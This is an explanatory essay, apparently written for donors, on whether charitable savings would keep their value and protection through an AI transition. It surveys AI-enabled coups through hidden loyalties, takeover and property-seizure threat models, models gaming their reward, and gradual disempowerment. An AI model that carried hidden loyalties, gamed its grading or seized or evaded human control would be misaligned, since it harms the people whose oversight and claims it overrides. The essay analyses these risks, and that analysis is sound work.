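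Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed OpenAI's recapitalization plan for over a year before issuing a "Statement of No Objection" in October 2025 (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also said he would not object. The charity received a 26% stake and a warrant. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Microsoft received about 27%.

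A simplified example shows why people disagree about whether the charity lost value. Suppose that investors' capped returns would have totalled $1 trillion, an invented figure, and that all of OpenAI's value went to its owners at once. The table ignores the warrant and any new shares.

| Value of OpenAI | Charity's part under the caps | Charity's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
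| $1.25 trillion | $0.25 trillion | $0.33 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the charity is better off under the new deal if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and worse off if it is worth more. So the deal gave it more money in futures where AI is an ordinary success and much less in futures where AI transforms the economy. A charity that wanted money mainly for a transition gave up the part of its claim best suited to that purpose.

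The warrant is supposed to restore some of this. OpenAI says the foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years, and that the stake and warrant together position it to be the largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. But fifteen years from the deal is 2040, which may be long after the transition. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI did not say how much equity "significant" meant. He also does not expect the company to honour the warrant, because in his view the nonprofit had already been expropriated once.

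The foundation may also find it awkward to enforce the warrant. According to OpenAI, all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and a second was due to step down from it within a year of the deal. If the company tried to renegotiate again, most of the people responsible for defending the foundation's claim would also be responsible for the company's success.

The investors had a stronger bargaining position because OpenAI needed their money and relied on Microsoft for much of its computing power. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI cloud services, but OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of them from Microsoft (Fortune (2025)). The charity had nothing comparable to withhold, and only two state officials represented its intended beneficiaries, all of humanity, in the negotiations.

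Most donors own ordinary shares and bonds, which many other investors hold and would defend. Renegotiation is a bigger danger to someone with an unusual contract, such as a company's promise to donate part of its profits if they become enormous. Korinek and Lockwood discuss such promises, known as windfall clauses, as a way to share the gains from AI. OpenAI's caps on investors' returns worked in a similar way, and they ended when the company was worth about $500 billion, before most of those returns could have reached them.

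### Would rulers still need anyone's consent?

So far, each threat has involved people who accept that courts and elections can stop them. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives a reason to doubt that this will last. It draws an analogy with the resource curse, in which some countries rich in oil or minerals have poor citizens and repressive governments. A ruler who lives on oil revenue doesn't need a healthy, educated population to tax, and so has less reason to provide schools or respect rights. Drago and Laine argue that AI could put companies and every government in this position, because machines would supply the income that now comes from people's work.

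Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. Drago and Laine therefore want to strengthen democratic institutions before AI replaces most workers. They also want to spread AI tools widely, so that people remain economically useful for longer, and to build defences against AI's worst dangers, so that governments have less excuse to centralise control.

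Savers who own shares passively are in some ways more dispensable to a state than workers have ever been. A state that no longer needed workers would still need capital such as data centres and power stations, but it would not need the people who own shares in them. If a government took over a foundation's shares in a chip company, the factories would run exactly as before.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, considers a faster route. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and enough refusals can defeat the attempt. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this obstacle. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways it could happen:

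- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to that one person.
- Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the government and army later adopt.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, build weapons or break into other people's computers.

Proposed defences against coups include AI systems that refuse to help with them, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to the most powerful systems among several institutions.

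What happens to savings afterwards would depend on what the new rulers want. They might leave most property alone to keep the economy running. Charities would have less protection than most owners, especially if they funded journalists, courts or opposition groups. Henry VIII set a precedent for taking endowments in particular when he closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1541 and took their land, much of which he sold to wealthy buyers. Private landownership expanded, while the charitable work the monasteries had paid for largely stopped.

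#### Why property might become safer

Other people expect the owners of AI to gain political power and use it to protect what they own. *Dos Capital* quotes the investor Paul Graham, who worries that rich people will turn money into political power by influencing elections, buying news media or paying for pardons. Sanders complained in June that AI companies were harder to negotiate with because they could spend money against their political opponents. If owners have that much influence, a bill to take half their stock may never pass.

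States also have to compete for investment. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its taxes. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. At 100% a year, this would take less than a year. A government that confiscated property during an AI boom could therefore quickly fall behind its rivals, and perhaps become unable to defend itself against them.

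This gives governments a strong reason to protect new investment, but a weaker one to protect old savings. A government could seize existing fortunes while promising generous terms to anyone who built a new data centre, although investors might not believe it. Competition also disappears if one country pulls far ahead of the others, or if the state builds the machines itself. Trammell and Patel note that a state could own all the capital in an economy without planning everything centrally, because AI entrepreneurs could run competing businesses on its behalf.

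Powerful owners do not necessarily protect small ones. The founders of an AI company might lobby against taxes on capital and also arrange for their own shares to carry all the votes. A foundation with a tiny stake would benefit from the lobbying but have no defence against the voting arrangement.

It is even less clear whether ordinary people could still force a government to respect their rights. Trammell and Patel suggest that people may have power because they can destroy things as well as because they are needed to produce them, and that AI may spread the ability to destroy widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. They think a society could find a way to keep power widely shared on some basis like this. A critic commented on their essay that such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. The weapons would also give the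 state a reason to want fewer people free to use them.

Spreading savings across several countries protects a donor against one government's tax or seizure. It would help much less against a coup in a country that went on to dominate the rest. The danger of AI systems themselves taking charge raises different questions about why anyone would respect human property.

### Who can own things in space?

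Trammell and Patel point out that new technology could let people keep productive capital in international waters and outer space, which no country governs. But under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, and being in space does not change who owns it. Countries must also authorise and supervise what their companies do there. A government on Earth could therefore still tax a solar-powered data centre in orbit, and shares in the company that owned it would still depend on courts on Earth.

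Natural resources are a harder case. Article II of the treaty forbids "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, use or occupation, or any other means. The article does not mention private owners or specify who owns metal mined from an asteroid. A 2015 United States law lets American citizens own and sell the space resources they obtain, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020, state that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation.

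Under the 1979 Moon Agreement, by contrast, the Moon and its resources are "the common heritage of mankind", and the resources cannot become anyone's property while they are still in place. Few countries have joined the agreement, and the United States, Russia and China have not.

Even countries that allow space mining have not settled how much territory a miner may keep. Suppose a company covers a crater with self-replicating machines and stays there for a century. It has not claimed the crater, but nobody else can use it. Whether this counts as appropriation by occupation under the Outer Space Treaty matters a great deal if whoever arrives first can expand much faster than everyone else. The treaty has no court of its own to decide the question, and any country can withdraw with a year's notice.

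A donor who wants to invest in what people might do in space can therefore buy stock in a company that launches rockets or builds satellites, but cannot buy secure title to an asteroid. The stock would give the donor a claim on any resources the company managed to keep, and how much it could keep would depend on agreements that countries have not yet made.

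## Would advanced AI systems respect human property?

The threats to savings described so far come mostly from other people, who might tax, renegotiate or seize a claim. But if AI systems came to run most of the economy, and perhaps the police and courts too, a donor's savings would be safe only if those systems had a reason to honour human claims.

### Why AIs might keep the law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks advanced AIs would have a good reason to respect human property, because they would need property law themselves. His 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values* compares life among far more capable AIs to retirement in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care more that the locals obey the law than that the locals share their values. If AIs kept the peace with people using the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on what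 they already owned.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes such a world. Its main inhabitants are ems, software copies of human brains that do nearly all the work. In a passage that Econlib (2016) quotes, humans live far from the em cities and mostly enjoy "a comfortable retirement on their em-economy investments". That retirement might be short, since Hanson thinks the em era may last only a year or two before something else follows. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain.

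Why wouldn't the AIs simply agree to rob everyone else? Overcoming Bias' *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers* answers with a question from an essay Hanson wrote in 1994: why don't short people revolt tonight and kill all the tall people? They would have to organise it, they might worry that blond people would be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Applied to AI, the argument has these premises:

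- Many AIs hold power, and none can dictate to the rest.
- They want different things, so they need law to settle their disputes.
- The same law protects people.
- Robbing one group takes costly coordination and makes every other group fear that it will be next.
- People are so involved in the AIs' economy that they would hear of a plot early, find allies and retaliate.
- AIs become powerful gradually and peacefully, and keep the law at every step.

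Hanson also argues that law is easier to get right than values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that older generations could pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties. He considers this far easier than proving that no later AI will ever have values its predecessors would dislike.

Historical support for the premise about fear is mixed. When Henry VIII took the monasteries' land, other landowners did not band together to defend property in general, and many of them bought the land. Hanson's readers also objected that genocide has not been rare over the past two centuries.

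*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* was written by someone who had doubted Hanson's claim but came to find it partly convincing. It starts by suggesting that a powerful AI would take someone's property if the property was worth more, after subtracting the cost of stealing it, than anything the owner might produce with it. Hanson's argument adds to that cost the damage theft would do to a legal system that the AIs rely on.

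Suppose people own a fraction s of the world's wealth, and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seized people's share, they would own everything, but they would trust each other less and have to spend a fraction c of it on guarding their property. They would be left with 1 − c instead of 1 − s, so they would gain only if s was greater than c. If the extra guarding cost 2% of all wealth, the AIs would gain a lot from the seizure if people owned half of all wealth, but would lose if people owned 1%. Dilution is bad for savers in other ways, but it would make their remaining property less tempting to take.

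### Laws that leave people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, thinks c would be close to zero. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines humanity alongside twenty superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any person) with different goals. He expects the superintelligences to cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because people cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so cannot take part in their deals.

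*Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers Hanson's kind of argument more directly. It questions whether there would be many AIs, since one might dominate the rest, or several might build a single successor to pursue their combined goals. It adds that even if there were many, they could respect each other's property and still take ours without considering it theft, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for collecting his hens' eggs.

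The AIs might also have better ways to build trust than watching how others treat humans. They might inspect each other's minds for honesty, or redesign themselves so that other AIs could easily verify their intentions. Humans could not do the same, so it would be clear who the agreement covered, and no AI would need to fear losing its property after humans lost theirs.

An analogy from Yudkowsky and Soares suggests that the law might not survive out of habit, even though AIs would start out under human institutions. They ask readers to imagine a city where, by law, mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it. They predict that humans would soon hold nearly all the power, although nobody could say exactly when or how.

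A defender of Hanson could reply that humans, unlike hens and mice, write contracts, run courts and own the companies that build the AIs. AIs would also differ in ability, and a weaker one might worry that if stronger AIs could rob humans for being slow, they would later rob it for the same reason. This reply is quite convincing while AIs cannot verify each other's intentions and still depend on human suppliers, customers and courts. It becomes much weaker once they can verify each other's intentions and do everything themselves. Hanson's argument is therefore more reassuring for a donor who plans to spend during the transition than for a foundation that plans to last for centuries.

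### When taking pays better than trading

People sometimes hope that trade would protect them, because two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Yudkowsky accepts the economics in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* and gives an example of two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
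|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes extra buns and exchanges 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Both countries save time, even though Freedonia is faster at making both foods.

This calculation assumes that the Sylvanians keep their land and go on working. It leaves out the possibility that Freedonia would do better to take over Sylvania. Yudkowsky points out that trade did not protect Native Americans from European settlers, because their labour was not necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land they lived on.

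Suppose a plot of land produces $20,000 a year when its human owner works it and $1 million when an AI does. The AI would gain far more by taking the land than by buying the owner's crops. But if someone enforces the owner's title, AIs will compete to rent the plot and may pay the owner close to $1 million a year. A saver should therefore care much more about whether property rights are enforced than about still having something useful to sell.

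Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that AIs would leave people alone because the solar system has plenty of resources for everyone. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up less than a billionth of its energy. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of a $170 billion fortune, which Arnault could easily afford but has no reason to pay. The comparison shows that an AI that doesn't care about people wouldn't leave the gap just because the sacrifice was small. Some AIs might still have a motive to do so, but Yudkowsky argues separately that developers don't know how to create one reliably.

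### Richer owners with a shrinking share

Horses show what can happen to workers who own nothing. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 but 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors had taken over their work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses this precedent in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* and notes that people, unlike horses, own capital and can organise politically.

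*Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises what Bostrom expects if cheap substitutes for workers arrive quickly in a world with little regulation and strong property rights. Wages could fall below what a person needs to live. Capital would earn all the income, making its owners very wealthy, and Bostrom thinks even tiny savings could grow into a vast fortune.

However, people might earn lower returns than machines. An investor with both money and skill can usually earn more than one with only money, and the machines would have more skill. If people could build AIs that faithfully did what they asked, those AIs could manage their savings and earn the same returns. Otherwise, the share of the economy that machines own would approach 100%.

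For example, suppose people start with 99% of all wealth and earn 20% a year, while machines start with 1% and earn 30%. If everyone reinvests everything, machines catch up after about 57 years. By then, people are about 35,000 times richer than when they started, but their share of all wealth has fallen to half and keeps falling.

Those figures assume perfect protection for property. Bostrom warns that people might have to spend their wealth much sooner if machines could gradually take it from them, or if guarding it became expensive. The researcher Carl Shulman, whom Bostrom credits, adds that political upheavals could come much faster. If AI society changed a thousand times faster than ours, a person who lived another 50 years would need its institutions to last through 50,000 years' worth of change.

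Even if the chance of a disaster was only 0.01% in each of those years, the institutions would have less than a 1% chance of lasting that long. If a donor waited ten calendar years, the institutions would have about a 37% chance of surviving the wait. These estimates may be too pessimistic, because a revolution that needed factories or armies could not happen a thousand times faster just because its planners thought faster. But they suggest that an ordinary decade could be a very long time to rely on AIs' institutions.

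### Were landowners in the same position?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who blogs as Beren, doubts that owners would keep control even in a peaceful transition. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares people to the landed aristocrats who dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, but within 100 to 200 years they had become at best a minor force.

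Beren gives several reasons. Land stopped being the most important kind of capital. Much of the growth came from new companies that outsiders could not easily buy into, as it did when computers arrived. Landowners also did not know how much a factory could earn on a given site, so they could not charge the highest rent its owner would have paid, and the people who ran the new businesses kept some of the gains.

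AI-run businesses could benefit from similar ignorance. Suppose an AI knows it can earn $30 by investing $100, while human lenders see only an ordinary borrower and charge $12. If the law let the AI keep the remaining $18, it could reinvest the money and eventually need no lenders. Beren argues that the original owners' share would steadily shrink even if they lost only 1% of it to newcomers in each round of growth. At that rate, it would take 69 rounds to halve. But Beren thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today. If owners kept only half of their share in each round, they would have less than 0.1% of the original share left after ten rounds.

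The leak matters less if AIs cannot own anything. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which Beren reposted on LessWrong, pointed out that AIs have no property rights under the existing system. While that lasts, money that investors fail to capture goes to human founders, managers and customers, so the investors' share shrinks but humanity's does not.

#### What happened in Britain

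British landowners kept their position longer than the comparison suggests. Factories had begun to spread by the late eighteenth century, but around 1880 about half of Britain's richest people and many of its cabinet ministers were still landowners. Some gained directly from industry because they owned coal mines, sold land to railways or collected rent in growing cities. The Duke of Bridgewater, for example, opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines.

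The decline was steeper after that. From the 1870s, cheap grain from America pushed down farm rents. Parliament gave most men the vote in 1884, introduced a new tax on inherited estates in 1894, and in 1911 took away the House of Lords' power to block most laws. Industrial technology contributed, since trains and steamships carried the grain, but voters and taxes caused much of the rest of the decline. Britain's landowners are therefore as much an example of the political risks to savings as of Beren's economic argument.

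Their slow decline should not reassure savers much if displacement depends on how much the economy grows rather than how many years pass. An economy growing at 2% a year, roughly Britain's rate in the nineteenth century, becomes 3.3 times larger in sixty years. At the 18% a year in Korinek and Suh's model of full automation, the same growth takes about seven years.

One commenter on the repost says the aristocrats' heirs are still very rich on average. Another replies that people notice the families who survived and forget French royalty, the Qing dynasty and others who lost everything. Beren's argument is about relative power, and he accepts that a minor rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. Similarly, he expects that with AI, investors who manage their money well may see it grow rapidly while their fraction of the economy shrinks towards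 zero.

Another commenter argues that people would keep most of the capital if they could build competitive AIs that were completely loyal. If aristocrats had owned 90% of all capital in 1800 and 90% of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them, the newcomers would have had no advantage in skill or information. As in Bostrom's similar point about returns, whether owners keep their share depends on whether their AIs really work for them.

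### Ownership without control

Shareholders already have limited control over companies, because managers know more and have more time to spend on each decision. Beren expects this to become much worse when AIs are the managers, because the AIs would think faster, coordinate better and work in industries that shareholders barely understood. People could lose practical control of their companies long before they lost legal ownership.

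In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend this concern from companies to whole societies. They argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government, even without a sudden leap in AI or any openly hostile AI. As in Drago and Laine's argument about governments, these institutions have less reason to serve people once AI replaces the workers, voters, soldiers and audiences they depend on.

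Suppose a foundation owns 5% of a shipping company managed by AI. Its trustees receive reports written by AI and vote on proposals that only another AI can evaluate. They drop their demand that people make the major decisions because the company would fall behind its rivals and its shares would lose value. The government could require human control, but it depends on taxes from companies like this one, whose AI lobbyists oppose the rule. The trustees still have legal title to the shares and receive dividends, but they can no longer change what the company does, and perhaps can't stop it from ending the dividends.

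Kulveit and colleagues call the possible result an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. They think preventing it would take extensive regulation and international coordination.

Critics say that human owners who stayed aware of the problem could still intervene by replacing managers, changing laws or banning certain uses of AI once the harm became obvious. Proponents reply that knowing about a danger does not remove the pressure to compete, and that AI developers already keep building technology they consider dangerous. The foundation's trustees could replace their AI manager, but probably only with another AI.

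*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the theory on different grounds. It finds that gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This may not hold, because AI developers rely on stable governments, investors and a long chain of chip suppliers. If human institutions started to fail, AI progress might slow too. A donor could also lose their savings in such a breakdown.

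Others don't think a peaceful loss of influence would necessarily be bad. A commenter on Beren's repost compares AIs to children who will inherit the world, and suggests that people could come to see sophisticated AIs as deserving a share of control. A donor who agreed might not mind a human foundation losing power to AIs if they used it well.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, propose giving AIs a reason to want property law to survive. They argue that under current law, people and AIs will probably end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

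Suppose each side gets 3 points if both stay peaceful and 1 point if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 points and the other gets 0. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, because it yields 4 points instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 instead of 0 against an attacker. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 point each.

Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies can. An AI that could keep what it earned would lose future trade by starting a war. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to change the payoffs because it gives an AI nothing to trade.

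If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 5 in the example, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side has to trust the other to remain peaceful. That may be hard if AIs become more powerful every year, because nobody could be sure that they would keep the original bargain rather than demand better terms later. Trade might also become less valuable once people have little to sell, and Yudkowsky's objection would then apply here too.

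Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, relies less on continued trade. He argues that AIs with property would have a stake in the existing legal system, and that each would fear losing its property if seizure became normal. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the interviewer describes a future in which AIs do basically all the work while people live off the land and companies they own, and Assadi agrees that he has this in mind.

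The interviewer then notes that people presumably would not own the AIs themselves. This matters a lot to shareholders in AI companies, because much of the expected profit comes from selling AI work without paying the AI. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) also discusses whether companies could profitably build AIs with rights. Assadi sees the problem as a useful incentive, because a company would have to make AIs willing to hand over some of their wages to cover the cost of creating them.

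A shareholder might still gain from AI rights. A share that will pay $4 next year, with dividends growing 2% a year and a required return of 7%, is worth $80 if the claim is safe. It is worth only about $50 to someone who sees a 3% chance each year of losing everything to an AI takeover. If AI rights reduced the dividend by a fifth, to $3.20, and the annual risk to 1%, the share would be worth about $53 to that person. If the risk fell by too little, the shareholder would lose.

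The proposal also conflicts with the hope that people will keep most of the world's wealth. AIs that can own property can accumulate it, so the rights that might prevent a violent seizure would also allow the gradual dilution Beren describes to begin. That tradeoff could be worthwhile for a donor who cares about purchasing power, but one who cares about wealth share would be accepting a shrinking share in return for a lower chance of losing everything at once.

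### Who would enforce a claim?

An AI is aligned if it reliably does what the people responsible for it intend. Whether savings survive depends on both alignment and how widely power is spread.

| | Many AIs with similar power | One AI or alliance dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AIs | Courts can enforce claims, and the main danger is other people | Savings depend on whoever controls the dominant AI |
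| Misaligned AIs | Shared law may protect people while breaking it costs more than it gains | Savings survive only if the AI has some reason of its own to spare them |

Alignment matters most in the systems that enforce the law. If a company's AI manager refuses to pay dividends but the courts and police are still reliable, shareholders can force it to pay. If the police use AI systems that no longer follow court orders, owning shares in a company with a well-behaved AI manager offers little protection. Bostrom similarly argues that laws and economic penalties cannot restrain an AI that is already strong enough to ignore everyone else.

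Experts disagree sharply about how soon this could happen. Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). He worries that training rewards AIs for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

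Hanson expects almost the opposite. He sees no more reason for AIs to exterminate people than for people today to exterminate retirees, as long as AIs gain power gradually and remain well integrated into human society. Christiano's three years would leave little time for such a gradual transition.

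## What could altruistic money still achieve afterwards?

Even if a donor's savings keep their purchasing power and legal protection through the transition, AI may have solved the problem the donor was saving for, or other people may have settled the important questions while the money was in the stock market.

### What would happen to today's causes?

Much of today's charity pays for things that AI could make very cheap, such as medicine, food and research. But low prices help poor people only if they have some income. Suppose a labourer earns $30 a day and spends $20 on food, rent and fuel. If automation cuts the wage by two-thirds, roughly as in Korinek and Suh's model, and halves the price of those necessities, the labourer earns $10 and needs all of it to get by.

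People have starved in similar circumstances. In 1943, a famine in Bengal killed two to three million people. The economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had nearly as much food as usual that year, but that wartime inflation had pushed the price of rice far above what rural labourers could pay. Historians still dispute the harvest figures.

An economy transformed by AI could easily afford to prevent poverty. Giving $1,000 a year to each of a billion people would cost $1 trillion, which is about 1% of world output today and would be 0.1% if output rose tenfold. Poverty could persist anyway, because governments mostly tax and help people within their own borders. The profits from AI might go to a few rich countries, while most of the world's poorest people live in Africa and South Asia.

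If that happened, a donor's money would be at least as useful as it is now. An extra $1,000 would still double the income of someone living on $1,000 a year, however rich everyone else had become, and a fund that had grown tenfold could help ten times as many people. If governments ended poverty instead, the donor could no longer use the money for that purpose but would have little reason to regret it.

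AI may invent medicines much faster than it can get them to patients. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that AI might invent thousands of drugs, which would still need human trials and regulators' approval. A donor could pay for the trials, or for clinics in places where patients cannot afford care.

History gives some reason to expect good opportunities in a richer world. MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that donors can do far more for people alive today than donors in 1920 or 1970 could do for their contemporaries. In the 1920s, nobody could send cheap life-saving medicines to the world's poorest people, because the technology did not exist. But this pattern depended on many people staying poor while others worked out how to help them, so it would not continue if AI ended poverty.

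Some problems grow with wealth. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), there were no factory farms in 1900, but by 2025 they slaughtered more than 70 billion land animals a year. AI could lower the price of meat substitutes or of meat itself. It might also create new causes, such as the treatment of digital minds that can suffer. If their developers designed them never to complain, these minds could not campaign for themselves as mistreated groups of people have.

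The value of funding research is harder to predict. A donor might pay $200,000 for a year of a human researcher's work. If an AI researcher could do the same work for $1,000, the same fund could buy 200 times as much. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* suggests directing AI researchers towards neglected subjects, including defences against biological weapons. But everyone else could hire them at the same price, and a donor gains nothing by paying for a discovery someone else has already made. The paper also raises the possibility that only a small elite will have access to the best AI medical, financial and strategic advice. Paying for wider access could then be a good use of money even if food and medicine were almost free.

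### Is this the hinge of history?

Donors who care mainly about the very long run worry instead that, by the end of the transition, someone may have decided how the next million years will go. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and MacAskill restated this idea in terms of money. He calls a time influential if someone can expect to do a lot of good by spending a given sum directly at that time, without investing it. His version of the hinge claim is that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live.

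MacAskill describes two views that might support the claim. One is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, which will end once people become wiser or spread to other planets. The other, which he calls value lock-in, is that someone will soon invent a technology that lets the people or AIs then in power keep their values in force indefinitely. The leading candidate for this technology is AI more intelligent than people.

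In 2020, MacAskill thought the hinge claim was probably false. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that any given person is among the million most influential is about one in a hundred million. Raising that chance to one in ten would require evidence about ten million times more likely to appear if the claim were true than if it were false. For a trial result that is just statistically significant, that ratio is about three. The case for lock-in rested on informal arguments, so MacAskill thought it much more likely that the people making them had made a mistake.

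He also argued that a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice, would have done better to leave money to the present than to spend it on what seemed important at the time. If knowledge keeps growing, people today should expect their successors to spend more wisely too.

*The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022) criticised both arguments and found ambiguities in MacAskill's definition of influence. MacAskill has since moved some way towards the hinge claim. He told 80,000 Hours that people who reasoned from the details of COVID-19, solar power and AI had made better predictions than those who expected long-run trends to continue. He also thinks the next five to ten years are special because investment in AI can grow only once from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one.

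A donor only needs to compare the present with the years the fund might reach, not settle whether this is the most influential time ever, because nobody can reliably send money to people a million years from now. This narrower comparison makes MacAskill's argument about knowledge more interesting. If AI produces centuries' worth of discoveries in a decade, the best-informed time to spend may come soon after the transition, as long as there is something left to decide.

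### From lock-in to worthless money

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the main case that AI could lock in important features of the future. They define a feature as locked in from a particular time if people were notably uncertain beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and have good reason to be much less uncertain afterwards. MacAskill explains their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

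A dominant government could lock in a constitution by training an AI to understand and enforce it, then putting that AI in charge of robot police and soldiers. The government would store copies of the AI in many places so that no single attack could destroy them all. Because the AI might drift from its original goals as it learned, the government would also keep the first version and reload it from time to time to check whether later versions still followed the constitution's original meaning. Countries that could inspect each other's AIs might enforce a treaty in the same way.

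Several more things have to be true before a donor should conclude that steering the transition matters far more than having money afterwards:

- Someone must actually achieve lock-in, and it must last.
- It must happen before the donor spends the money.
- The locked-in arrangements must leave money with little to change.
- Money spent earlier must be able to affect those arrangements.

No government has lasted even a few thousand years, but rulers so far have died and have depended on officials who could disobey them. AI could remove both limits. Even so, Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, admits in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his main discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, will fall by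 about a third this century. Two-thirds would remain, though much of that could be luck that no donor can influence.

Lock-in could easily come too early for a patient donor. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. Forethought calls this lock-in escape velocity. The point of no return could therefore pass before anyone had the technology for permanent control, and a foundation that planned to start spending five years after that point would be too late.

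The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that lock-in makes money useless. Whether a donor's savings stay useful depends on which rules are locked in. A permanent dictatorship might let people buy only what the dictator approved of. But a permanent constitution that protected property and free exchange would make savings safer than they are now, because no later parliament could confiscate them.

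It is also unclear how much early money can do. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped all of later history but had no way of knowing it. He calls such a time pivotal but not influential, since nobody could have put money to good use. Donors today may be in a milder version of that position. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists actions people could take now to improve the long-run future, but describes them as only potential actions at this stage.

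MacAskill gives a simple way to value better information. If a donor has a 60% chance of making the right choice now, and a successor would have an 80% chance, letting the successor decide is worth up to a fifth of the value of a right choice. But if the chance that lock-in removes the choice before then is more than one in four, the successor's overall chance falls below 60%, and the donor should choose now.

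None of this matters much to a donor who wants to feed or treat people alive after the transition. Even if the world's constitution never changed again, that donor could still help them unless the new rulers forbade it.

### Buying from people who have enough

Money may also achieve more after the transition than it ever has. Most things people want for themselves add less to their lives as they get more of them. A second home adds less than the first, and a thousandth adds almost nothing. Many altruistic aims are different, because saving the thousandth life does as much good as saving the first. Someone who became a million times richer might therefore spend nearly all their money on doing good, even if they only weakly wanted to.

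Forethought finds this only partly convincing. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, yet they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some selfish desires may also never level off. A person might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has.

If altruists can trade with owners, they don't need the owners to be generous. A collector with a small fraction of the world's wealth can buy most of the surviving coins with Julius Caesar's portrait, because nearly everyone else would rather have the money. People can also trade for moral reasons. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can agree to recycle in exchange for Annie not littering, and both will think the world has improved.

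In Forethought's most ambitious example, most people want a pleasant, fairly familiar future, while a small group wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted if the majority had the Milky Way and the small group had every other galaxy within reach.

#### A bargain over a hundred galaxies

A small example with invented numbers shows why the price might be low. An owner has 99 galaxies. An altruist has one galaxy and a plot of land on Earth next to the owner's house. The owner's benefit from x galaxies is

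100x / (x + 1)

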